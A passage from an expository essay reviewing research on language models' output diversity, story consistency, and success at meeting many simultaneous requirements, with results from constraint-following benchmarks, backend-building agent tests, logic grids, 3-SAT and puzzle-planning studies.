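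These scores are hard to interpret, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style and length. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The repetition is therefore real, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same question.

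Schaeffer and colleagues used a simpler measure that needs no similarity score. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this is close to a worst case.

Neither team measured how often people would choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Without human answers for comparison, the counts show that models repeat themselves but not whether they do so more than people.

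Users can reduce the repetition a little. When the prompt asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Some of the sameness comes from the later stages of training. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared a small Llama model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and please users. The earlier version's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, but another model scored the later version's answers 5.95 times as high for quality. Both versions write one token at a time, so that does not explain the difference. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarises research showing that raising the temperature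 does not restore the lost variety.

### Originality that a program can score

Nobody can search everything a commercial model was trained on to find out whether a story it writes is new. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, avoided this problem by inventing four small tasks for which they controlled all the relevant training data. Nagarajan is also one of the two researchers behind the path-star experiment.

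One of the tasks imitates a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last, because it connects shoes to spies. In the task, a hidden network links each parent to several children. The model sees examples that list two children and then their parent, and it has to produce new ones. In a second task, the model has to produce three points that are all linked to one another. In the other two, it writes a scrambled list of links that must join up into a single circle in one task and a single line in the other.

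Every output therefore has to meet a hard constraint, although a great many outputs would do. The score also requires originality and variety:

creativity = number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data / number of outputs

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are valid. If 60 of the valid outputs are copies of training examples, and the other 30 include only 20 distinct outputs, the model scores 20%. It would score 90% if validity were the only criterion.

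The experimenters compared ordinary next-token training with a diffusion model and with next-token training supplemented by the placeholder training from the path-star experiment, in which the network predicts all the tokens of an example at once. Adding placeholder training to a Gemma model with two billion parameters raised creativity on all four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on the two that used a hidden network. Among much smaller models, diffusion scored up to five times as high as next-token training, while placeholder training helped little or not at all. The next-token models lost most of their points by repeating training examples.

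Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the result to the same kind of shortcut as in the path-star experiment. During training, the network is given both children before it has to predict the parent, so it only needs to find the parent they share and never learns to choose a parent first. To predict the second child from the first, it then has to learn which children go together, pair by pair. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, while a network that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 5,000 links between parents and children.

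The team also added randomness to the input. They put a meaningless random string in front of each training example and supplied a new string for each output. The models then produced varied and original outputs even when they always chose the most likely token. With the Gemma model, this worked better than temperature sampling, which on its own produced almost nothing original. The team speculates that a random string at the start lets the model work out one plan, so it does not have to process many plans at every token. The method requires training with these strings, and on two tasks the small model's gain depended on a common sampling setting that restricts the choice of tokens.

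These results don't carry over directly to current models. The networks were small, and the theory predicts that the gap will shrink as training data grows. The experiments did not cover reasoning models, which could choose the parent in their chain of thought before writing the answer. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this would be efficient when there are too many candidates to write out. In a more realistic test on news summaries, training the larger models to predict several tokens at once made their summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every dataset.

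Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt the popular claim, because it found a drawback of next-token training in open-ended work, the kind that is supposed to be safe.

### Requirements that readers rarely check

A long story has requirements that nobody writes into the prompt. Characters should not mention facts they haven't learned yet, and a journey that takes three days in one chapter should not take an hour in another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, found that models often contradict themselves in stories of tens of thousands of words. Most of the errors concerned facts and the order of events, and they tended to appear around the middle of the story. They were also more common in passages where the model's next-token probabilities were spread over more options.

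*ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer consistency errors per page in stories four times as long. But if the number of errors per page halves while the length quadruples, the story still contains twice as many errors.

This kind of failure rarely shows up in short excerpts. Suppose a model contradicts itself at random, on average once every 10,000 words. About 96% of its 450-word excerpts would contain no contradiction, but only about 0.03% of its 80,000-word novels would contain none. A blind test on excerpts would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the model could write a consistent novel.

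Other requirements of good fiction conflict with what developers train assistants to do. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did well on local consistency and clarity, but both scored below 8% on leaving a mystery unresolved. The paper's own model scored 32.2%, though its developers had an interest in choosing tests that it would do well on. They suggest that assistants explain too much because their training rewards clearing up uncertainty. If so, different training could fix the problem without changing how models produce text.

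The contrast between prose and engineering therefore comes partly from how each is judged. An inspector tests whether a part meets every requirement, whereas most readers in these studies gave an overall impression of one short text. If publishers rejected every novel with an inconsistent timeline, open-ended writing would look much less like a strength of language models, and many human novelists would fail too. But publishers have little reason to be so strict, since readers can enjoy a novel despite inconsistencies such as a change in a character's eye colour.

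## Does success fall as requirements are added?

A model can become less likely to meet every requirement as the list grows, for two reasons. Each added requirement is another chance to fail, even if the model handles each one as well as before. The model may also handle each one less well because it has more to keep track of. The first effect would apply to any imperfect person or machine, so only a fall in the success rate per requirement is evidence that models cope badly with long lists.

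Two experiments from 2026 vary the number of requirements directly. One uses short texts written to artificial rules, and the other uses working web backends.

### One to twelve rules for a short text

Vasileva's test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses 36 kinds of rule, all of which a short program can check. Some concern single letters or words, such as a ban on the letter "e". Others concern the whole text, which may have to contain an exact number of words, state its own word count correctly, or begin every sentence with the last word of the previous one. Each prompt contains one to twelve rules, and each rule's settings come from the same range regardless of how many other rules the prompt contains.

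A screening program rejects combinations with known contradictions, such as a required word that contains a forbidden letter. It rejects about 32% of random combinations of four rules and 98% of combinations of twelve. It doesn't produce a sample answer to confirm that the rules can all be met together, so a few of the remaining prompts could still be impossible.

Vasileva gave 4,527 prompts to each of 15 models, including Llama 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Per-requirement success fell smoothly as the number of rules, k, increased:

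per-requirement success = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule therefore cut the average success rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. The rate of meeting every rule at once fell much faster. With eight rules, the models met each rule about 41% of the time but met all eight 5.7% of the time. With twelve, they met them all 1.4% of the time.

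The average hides large differences between models:

| Per-requirement success | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Joint success first below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 rules |

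For 12 of the 15 models, joint success was below half at three rules or fewer.

GPT-5.5 became less reliable on each rule as others were added, and this lowered its chance of meeting all of them more than the number of rules alone did. If it had met each of eight rules as reliably as it met a single one, and failures were independent, it would have met all eight about 88% of the time. At its actual rate of 80.2% per rule, the same calculation gives 17%.

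### Why 0.41 to the eighth power is not 5.7%

If a text had an independent 41% chance of meeting each rule, it would have a 0.41⁸, or about 0.08%, chance of meeting all eight. The measured rate is about 70 times higher.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over models with very different rates. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power gives 17% for GPT-5.5, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 1% for each of the others. The average of these 15 results is about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of it.

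Prompts differ too, because some rules are much easier than others. Suppose a model meets 80% of the rules in half of its prompts and 2% in the other half. Its average is 41%, which would predict a joint success rate of about 0.08% on eight rules, but the actual rate is half of 0.8⁸, or about 8%. Vasileva allowed for these differences by multiplying the individual success rates of the rules in each prompt. Measured joint success with eight rules was still about four percentage points higher than this prediction.

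Some failures also come in groups. Models were supposed to put their answers between tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the scoring program read the whole response, including any working, and many rules failed at once. Across the solvable prompts, Gemini met 42.1% of individual rules and met every rule in 39.4% of prompts. Vasileva attributes this almost all-or-nothing pattern to the tags. Refusals probably have a similar effect, since a refusal is likely to break several rules. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed.

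Failures on any two rules were nearly independent on average. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means that two failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. The strongest correlations were between rules that a single mistake can break together. For example, one rule requires an exact number of sentences, and another requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word. A text with the wrong number of sentences breaks both, and their correlation was 0.50. Almost no pair was easier to meet together than separately, so a user can't make up for a long list by choosing rules that go well together.

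This near-independence is partly due to the rules Vasileva selected. Candidate rules that fixed several features of a text at once conflicted with too many others. One required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence, which fixes the number, length and order of the sentences. Vasileva replaced it with a looser rule. Engineering requirements often share variables in this way, so their failures may be much less independent.

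The pattern can depend heavily on the task. An earlier version of Vasileva's study also tested models on selecting objects in computer-generated images according to one to eight rules. The correlation between failures on this task was 0.89, because a model that misinterpreted the image tended to fail every rule. Models that interpreted the image accurately performed almost as well when rules were added.

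### Which rules fail first

Rules about the structure and order of a text lost about twice as much of their original success rate per added rule as rules about particular words or letters. The table compares success on a rule by itself with the average over all prompts that included it:

| Rule | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
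| Spell a word with the first letters of the sentences | 99% | 50% |
| Put the first words of the sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

Vasileva also gave partial credit to distinguish near misses from complete failures. A text of 48 words scores 0.96 when the target is 50, although it fails the rule. For the rule that no word may appear twice, models averaged 79% on partial credit but passed only 28% of the time. They evidently applied the rule, but not throughout the text. As requirements were added, performance tended to fall fastest on rules with a large gap between partial credit and pass rate.

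This only partly fits the argument that errors compound with length. A ban on one word also applies at every point in a text, yet models followed it 90% of the time. The rules on which success fell fastest usually required a running count or a record of what the model had already written. The exact order of difficulty also depends on which rules are tested. In the earlier version, which had 30 kinds of rule, success fell fastest on rules about relations between items.

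### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three ways to raise joint success, each on three models.

Asking a model to write a plan first made no consistent difference. In the planning test, GPT-5.5's joint success fell below half at eight rules without a plan and at seven with one. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the instruction to plan only 56% of the time, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always followed it, so the result does not come from models ignoring the request.

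Asking the models to check and revise their own text raised joint success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek, the weakest of the three, and by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7.

Giving each model five tries at a prompt, and having a program pick out any text that met every rule, raised joint success by at most 22 to 24 points, depending on the model. The formula for independent retries predicted increases of 51 to 54 points. The texts were nearly always different, but a model that fails on a prompt once will probably fail on it again. By contrast, a text that breaks one rule is only slightly more likely to break another.

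With self-correction and retries, models could handle only one or two more rules. Vasileva concludes that the main remedy is to make models follow each rule more reliably.

### How much of the fall is due to the test

Nobody needs an essay that never repeats a word. An ordinary program could also count the words in a draft for the model, but Vasileva excluded tools to measure what models can do by themselves.

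The limit on output length still had a large effect. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any working. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's limit to 16,384 moved it from tenth place to second. With a higher limit and no instruction to plan, DeepSeek's joint success fell below half at five rules instead of three. These results are consistent with the theory of written working, since a low limit cuts the working short. Some low scores therefore reflect the token limit as well as the model's ability.

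The checkers also failed some correct responses and passed some useless ones. Vasileva used Claude Opus 4.6 to re-examine samples of near misses and then corrected several faults in the scoring programs. One fault remained in the checker for a rule that requires items in the right order. About 27% of the sampled failures on that rule were correct lists that the program could not parse. Of the responses that passed a rule requiring blocks of code, 82% contained empty blocks, which satisfied the rule but would be useless to a programmer.

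### Adding structure to a web backend

A web backend is the program on a server that stores data and answers requests from a website or app. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build one from an empty folder, for a blogging site with users, articles and comments. The specification listed 19 operations and the exact form of each request and reply. It stayed the same throughout the experiment, while the rules about how to build the program varied:

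- **Architecture:** the code must have four layers, each in its own folder, and a lower layer must not depend on a higher one.
- **Database:** the program must store its data in PostgreSQL or, in other tasks, in SQLite.
- **Database library:** the program must reach the database through a named library that translates between program objects and database tables, called an object-relational mapper.

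These rules can be combined in ten ways, from none to all three. Dente and colleagues tested each combination in eight web frameworks, which are libraries that handle the routine parts of a backend, making 80 tasks. After an agent finished, a program sent 32 requests to its server and made 291 checks on the replies. Other programs checked the code for the required structure, and a run that broke a structural rule scored zero.

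The experiment covered seven models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and five open models, including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Each worked in one or both of two harnesses, one that gives a model only a command line and a fuller one called OpenHands. To save money, Dente and colleagues ran three of the models, including GPT-5.2, on only 16 of the tasks.

Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the checks when there were no structural rules. Their average scores were:

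| Structural rules | Checks passed | Runs that passed everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 51% |
| One | 67% | 35% |
| Two | 53% | 18% |
| Three | 49% | 17% |

The share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when the number of structural rules rose from zero to three. The smallest drop was 14 points, for GPT-5-mini in OpenHands, and the largest was 45, for Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same harness. Average input per run rose from about 1.0 million tokens with no structural rules to 3.1 million with all three.

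Some of the detailed results are noisy. In the smaller set of tasks, GPT-5.2 passed 27% of the checks with two rules and 48% with three, but each figure comes from only 12 runs. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming a database library may have helped GPT-5.2 by making the intended design clearer. If so, an extra requirement can make a task easier by removing a choice that a model might get wrong.

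### More requirements or more work?

Dente and colleagues measured the effect of each rule by comparing tasks that differed only in that rule. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the share of checks passed by 19 percentage points, SQLite by 14 and the layered architecture by 9. Requiring the two database libraries lowered it by 1.5 and 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

The decline therefore depends much more on what the rules require than on how many there are. Without a database rule, an agent can choose the simplest way to store data, such as keeping it in the program's memory. Requiring a database adds a component that has to work correctly with everything else. Naming a library only restricts how the program accesses the database, and it barely reduced success. The experiment shows that a realistic backend is harder to build than a loosely specified one, but it can't separate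 the effect of having more instructions to remember from the effect of having more work to do.

Few runs failed because an agent broke a structural rule. Removing the structural checks from the scoring raised no model's result by more than 2.7 points at any level. Dente and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the failures of two models, Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax, in the simpler harness. Explicit violations of a structural rule made up about 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs and none of MiniMax's. In about 71% of each model's failed runs, the server started and had the right routes but behaved incorrectly.

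For Qwen3-Coder-Next, 26% of these logic errors were database queries that ran but returned the wrong data, and 21% were crashes in the database code. Another 23% were faults in the login system, mostly from misreading the token that identifies a user. Half of MiniMax's 20 logic errors occurred because the Fastify framework rejects a certain type of request if its body is empty. A person also labeled 50 of Qwen's errors and agreed with GPT-5.2's labels on 49.

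The failures were also far from independent. MiniMax in OpenHands passed 95.6% of the checks when there were no structural rules. If failures were independent, it would have passed all 291 checks in about two runs per million, but it passed them all in 42% of runs. The other runs averaged about 22 failed checks each. A later request may use an article or login token that an earlier one created, so one bug can make many checks fail, and one repair can fix many of them. Multiplying per-requirement success rates can therefore badly underestimate joint success when requirements are linked.

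### The same specification in different frameworks

The choice of framework mattered about as much as the structural rules. Averaged over three models and both harnesses, agents passed these shares of the checks:

| Framework | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Express | 51% |
| Koa | 51% |
| Flask | 49% |
| aiohttp | 38% |
| Fastify | 32% |
| Django | 25% |
| FastAPI | 24% |
| Hono | 19% |

Every framework had the same specification and tests. The frameworks at the top leave most things for the programmer to write out, while Django and FastAPI do more automatically, through conventions that the agent has to know. Hono needs an extra adapter to run in the experiment's environment, and Dente and colleagues suspect that this step was rare in the models' training data. Counting the requirements in the prompt would miss these differences, because a framework's conventions act as unstated requirements.

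The ranking also varied by model. In the simpler harness, Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63% of the checks with FastAPI, while GPT-5-mini passed 21%. Differences in training are a more likely explanation for this gap than next-token prediction alone, because both models predict the next token.

Dente and colleagues also removed features from working backends and asked agents to put them back. These 20 tasks each involved between 161 and 2,604 lines of code, and the agents had to infer the project's structure from the code that remained. GPT-5.2 completed 50% of the tasks in the simpler harness and 55% in OpenHands. No other model reached 50%. The difficulty therefore also arises in existing projects, but these results don't measure how much of it comes from structural requirements, because the tasks were never run without them.

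### Much longer lists

Yun, Peng and Shang (2025), in *ULTRABENCH*, asked models to write a single text that met about 75 checkable requirements and five softer ones, such as tone. They adapted real web pages to fit the requirements, so at least one valid text existed for each prompt. GPT-4.1 did best, meeting 80% of the checkable requirements, but none of the seven models in the main comparison ever met them all.

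We learn little from the zero, because a model that met each requirement 80% of the time, with independent failures, would meet all 75 about once in 18 million attempts. The test set has only 1,293 prompts.

Grouping related requirements in the prompt raised GPT-4.1's per-requirement success from 80% to 84%, while asking for a plan first lowered it slightly. Yun and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on texts that met the requirements. Its success on checkable requirements rose from 71% to 76%, and it met all of them in 0.8% of its texts, up from none. But its success on the softer requirements fell from 83% to 58%, so training for one part of a specification can make a model worse at another.

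Success falls more slowly when the requirements are closer to office work. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on writing marketing emails and similar texts with 1 to 20 requirements. The average share of requirements met did not clearly fall until there were more than about 15. However, many of the requirements were easy, such as avoiding contradictions, and the scoring counted half-met requirements as met. Some pairs of requirements also conflicted. For several models, having to use given keywords made it harder to reach a readability target, a mild form of the coupling found in engineering.

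The newest tests support different explanations for the decline. *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, an August 2026 study of three commercial models, attributes it to interference between instructions, whereas Vasileva found mostly independent failures. It also reports that rewriting the list of instructions before use helps smaller models but is unnecessary for the best ones. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) argues that earlier tests change the task's difficulty along with the number of instructions, so a fall in success can't be attributed to number alone. This criticism applies strongly to the backend experiment and less to Vasileva's, which kept the difficulty of individual rules about the same at every length.

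One way to meet the objection is to use many copies of the same simple instruction. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Jaroslawicz and colleagues did this in 2025 by asking 20 models to include between 10 and 500 given keywords. The strongest models' performance was stable up to a certain number of keywords and then declined more sharply. That number was well above the five or six rules at which Vasileva's models broke down, which suggests that there is no single number of requirements a model can handle.

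Many professional instructions are harder to follow because they depend on one another. Surge AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models, built its ComplexConstraints benchmark from 75 requests by people such as film producers and restaurant managers. In one, a weekly staff schedule must meet 18 interlocking conditions, including languages, days off, training and religious restrictions on handling pork. The best models score under 40%, as judged by another model. Training a small model on 1,000 similar examples raised the share of conditions it met from 58% to 73%, almost level with a model about 60 times its size.

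### What stronger models change

GPT-5.2 was the strongest commercial model in the backend experiment, but Vasileva's test shows that such results can quickly become outdated. With eight rules, GPT-5.2 met 23% of individual rules and the later GPT-5.5 met 80%. Joint success fell below half at two rules for GPT-5.2 and at seven for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better partly because it refused less often, but both models produce text one token at a time, so the earlier limit was not a fixed property of next-token prediction.

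Neither experiment includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and we can't infer from their progress on freelance projects how many requirements they can meet at once. To meet 75 independent requirements half the time, a model needs a success rate of about 99.1% on each while handling all 75 together. GPT-5.5 had a 98.4% success rate when it was given only one requirement.

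## Can a model plan for requirements that apply later?

Failures on Vasileva's rules were nearly independent, so a writer could largely deal with the rules one at a time. This doesn't work when constraints are coupled, because a choice can satisfy every requirement considered so far and still make a later one impossible to meet.

### A small logic grid

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give the example of three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold live in one house each. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

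1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Suppose a solver starts by choosing who lives in the first house. Clue 1 leaves only Eric and Peter as options, and no clue mentions Eric's house. But if the solver picks Eric, the milk drinker is in the first house, and clue 4 requires a cook to live further left, where there is no house.

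Starting with clue 4 avoids the mistake. Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker is in the second or third house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric therefore lives in the third house and the cook in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house, so he is the cook. Peter lives in the first house, drinks tea and gardens, and Eric is the photographer.

The number of requirements is a poor measure of difficulty. A different set of clues, also six, could lead to the same solution by placing Peter, the tea drinker and the gardener in the first house, and Arnold, the water drinker and the cook in the second. The solver would then only have to copy them down and fill in the third house. Dropping a clue can also make a puzzle easier. Without clue 6 of the original puzzle, three grids are valid, and a solver who needs only one can pick any of them.

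Lin and colleagues use two other measures. The first is the number of possible grids before applying the clues, which is (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M attributes. This is 216 for the example and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes. The second is the number of times the Z3 solver reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. If that number is zero, simple deduction is usually enough.

### Scores on logic grids

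The ZebraLogic benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, and a model must fill in every cell correctly to solve one. These scores are from early 2025:

| Model | Under 10³ possible grids | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97% | 92% | 78% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 96% | 74% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 29% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81% | 23% | 2% | 0% |

The first two are reasoning models, and their advantage grows with puzzle size until the largest group, where they also struggle. An earlier version of o1 wrote about ten times as much reasoning as GPT-4o. It wrote roughly 400 tokens per contradiction on puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, but above 30 the amount levelled off.

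Repeated attempts were a weaker substitute. With 128 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 69% of puzzles at least once, up from 32% with one attempt. On the largest puzzles, the share solved rose only from 0.5% to 7%.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) added 400 harder puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes. It tested small open models and, on the original benchmark, limited each response to 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason at length solved 27.5% of the puzzles, while a version trained to answer more directly solved 66.1%. The limit probably cut the first model's reasoning short. A third version solved none of the largest puzzles by itself, but 51.5% when it only translated the clues for a solver and could revise its translation.

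### The critical ratio

Random satisfiability problems show more precisely how difficulty depends on the number of constraints. In 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to make every clause true. A clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which rules out one in eight assignments of true and false to the variables. For n variables and m random clauses, the average number of solutions is therefore:

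average number of solutions = 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

With 50 variables, the average number of solutions is about 1.8 billion for 100 clauses, 500 for 213 clauses and 0.005 for 300 clauses. The average can mislead, because a few formulas with many solutions raise it while many others have none.

As the number of variables grows, the change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable becomes very sharp. Methods from physics predict this change at about 4.267 clauses per variable. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that large random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost certainly unsolvable. Whether the threshold settles at one fixed value for 3-SAT is still open.

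Conventional solvers take longest near this ratio. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) explains that a solver quickly finds one of the many solutions when clauses are few, and quickly reaches contradictions that prove there is no solution when clauses are plentiful. In between, any solutions lie in separate clusters, and within each cluster many variables can take only one value. A solver may need an exhaustive search to detect that an early choice was wrong. By analogy, a bracket is hardest to design when its loads, mass limit and envelope leave almost no valid shapes, regardless of the number of requirements.

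### Language models on satisfiability

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presented 3-SAT problems as restaurant orders. Each diner was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked. Near the critical ratio, accuracy fell to about 10% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that did not write out long reasoning before answering. The problems had at most ten dishes, so there were at most 1,024 possible orders to check.

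DeepSeek-R1 did better on the hard problems than those models did on the easy ones. The working it generated, one token at a time, resembled a tree search in which it tried a value, found a contradiction and went back.

Larger problems still caused trouble. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on pairs of formulas that differed by one small edit, such as adding a "not". One formula in each pair had a solution and the other did not. A model that always answers "solvable" gets half of the formulas right but no pair fully right, while random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. Many models were strongly biased toward one answer.

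GPT-5 classified both formulas correctly in 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% of pairs with 50. The second figure is rough because only about 20% of its runs on the larger formulas finished in time. Its accuracy stayed much higher on 2-SAT, where each clause has two parts and a fast general method exists. The difficulty depends on the kind of constraint as well as the number of variables.

Zhang and colleagues also converted the 3-SAT formulas into problems about packing objects into a three-dimensional space. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80% of the time, so their performance on abstract logic gives some indication of how they handle geometric constraints.

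### Planning tasks in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro's total of 245 solved planning tasks hides large differences between domains. Corrêa and colleagues gave it 45 tasks in each:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best overall conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 23 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile | 25 | 21 |
| Rovers | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 |

Spanner and Childsnack have repetitive action patterns, which suit the models. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This takes more moves than necessary, but it removes most of the need to look ahead, because no early move can block a later one.

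Sokoban has no such shortcut, since a box pushed into a corner can never come out. That may help explain the low score, but it can't be the whole explanation. Early mistakes also cause problems later in Floortile, because robots can't cross tiles they have painted, yet Gemini did better than the conventional planner there.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A much-debated paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), argues that reasoning models have a more basic limit. It tested them on four puzzles that become harder as pieces are added:

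- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap red and blue checkers on a line by sliding or jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
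- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about four checkers of each colour, which take 24 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

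The models also began to write shorter reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help.

### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in the River Crossing experiment. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the experiment counted every failure on these cases against the models.

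He also argued that long move lists ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. But he acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. When he asked for a program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

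Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped the unsolvable River Crossing cases and the largest towers. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. An output limit can't explain such early errors. Turning off random sampling didn't prevent the collapse.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided the Tower of Hanoi into short stages so that the model never had to write a long answer. Gemini still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing problems, it had little difficulty with two or three pairs and reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. These are more tightly constrained than the 100-pair problem because few sequences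 of crossings work.

The Tower of Hanoi finding therefore holds for 2025 models that had to write out every move without tools. The River Crossing result does not generalise even to other 2025 models, and neither result establishes a permanent limit.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported similar collapses on nine puzzles, testing models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that a model relies on superficial patterns.

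But a model's success rate can also collapse suddenly when its accuracy per move is constant. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and can't correct a mistake, it solves the Tower of Hanoi 94% of the time with six disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. A careful person would show the same pattern. The timing of the first mistake is more telling than the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If its accuracy per move were constant, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier.

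### Rules for a word and rules for a whole text

In *CTGBench*, Weng, Weng and Cheng attribute failures like these to left-to-right writing, which they say makes models short-sighted. Their benchmark includes local constraints, which apply to each token or word, such as starting every word with "A", and global constraints, which apply to the whole text, such as using exactly 20 words. Hybrid prompts combine one of each.

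They tested five models on the same 1,837 prompts. The last column multiplies the first two success rates, which gives the expected hybrid score if failures were independent:

| Model | Local | Global | Hybrid | Local × global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9% | 11.1% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 22.8% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2% | 15.0% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 24.6% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
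| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2% | 45.2% | 25.1% | 34.4% |

No model exceeded 25.1% on the hybrid prompts, but only Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the multiplication predicts, and two models did better. The comparison is approximate because the hybrid prompts use different templates from the others. Still, having two separate chances to fail mostly explains the low hybrid scores, so they provide little evidence that combining constraints is especially difficult in itself.

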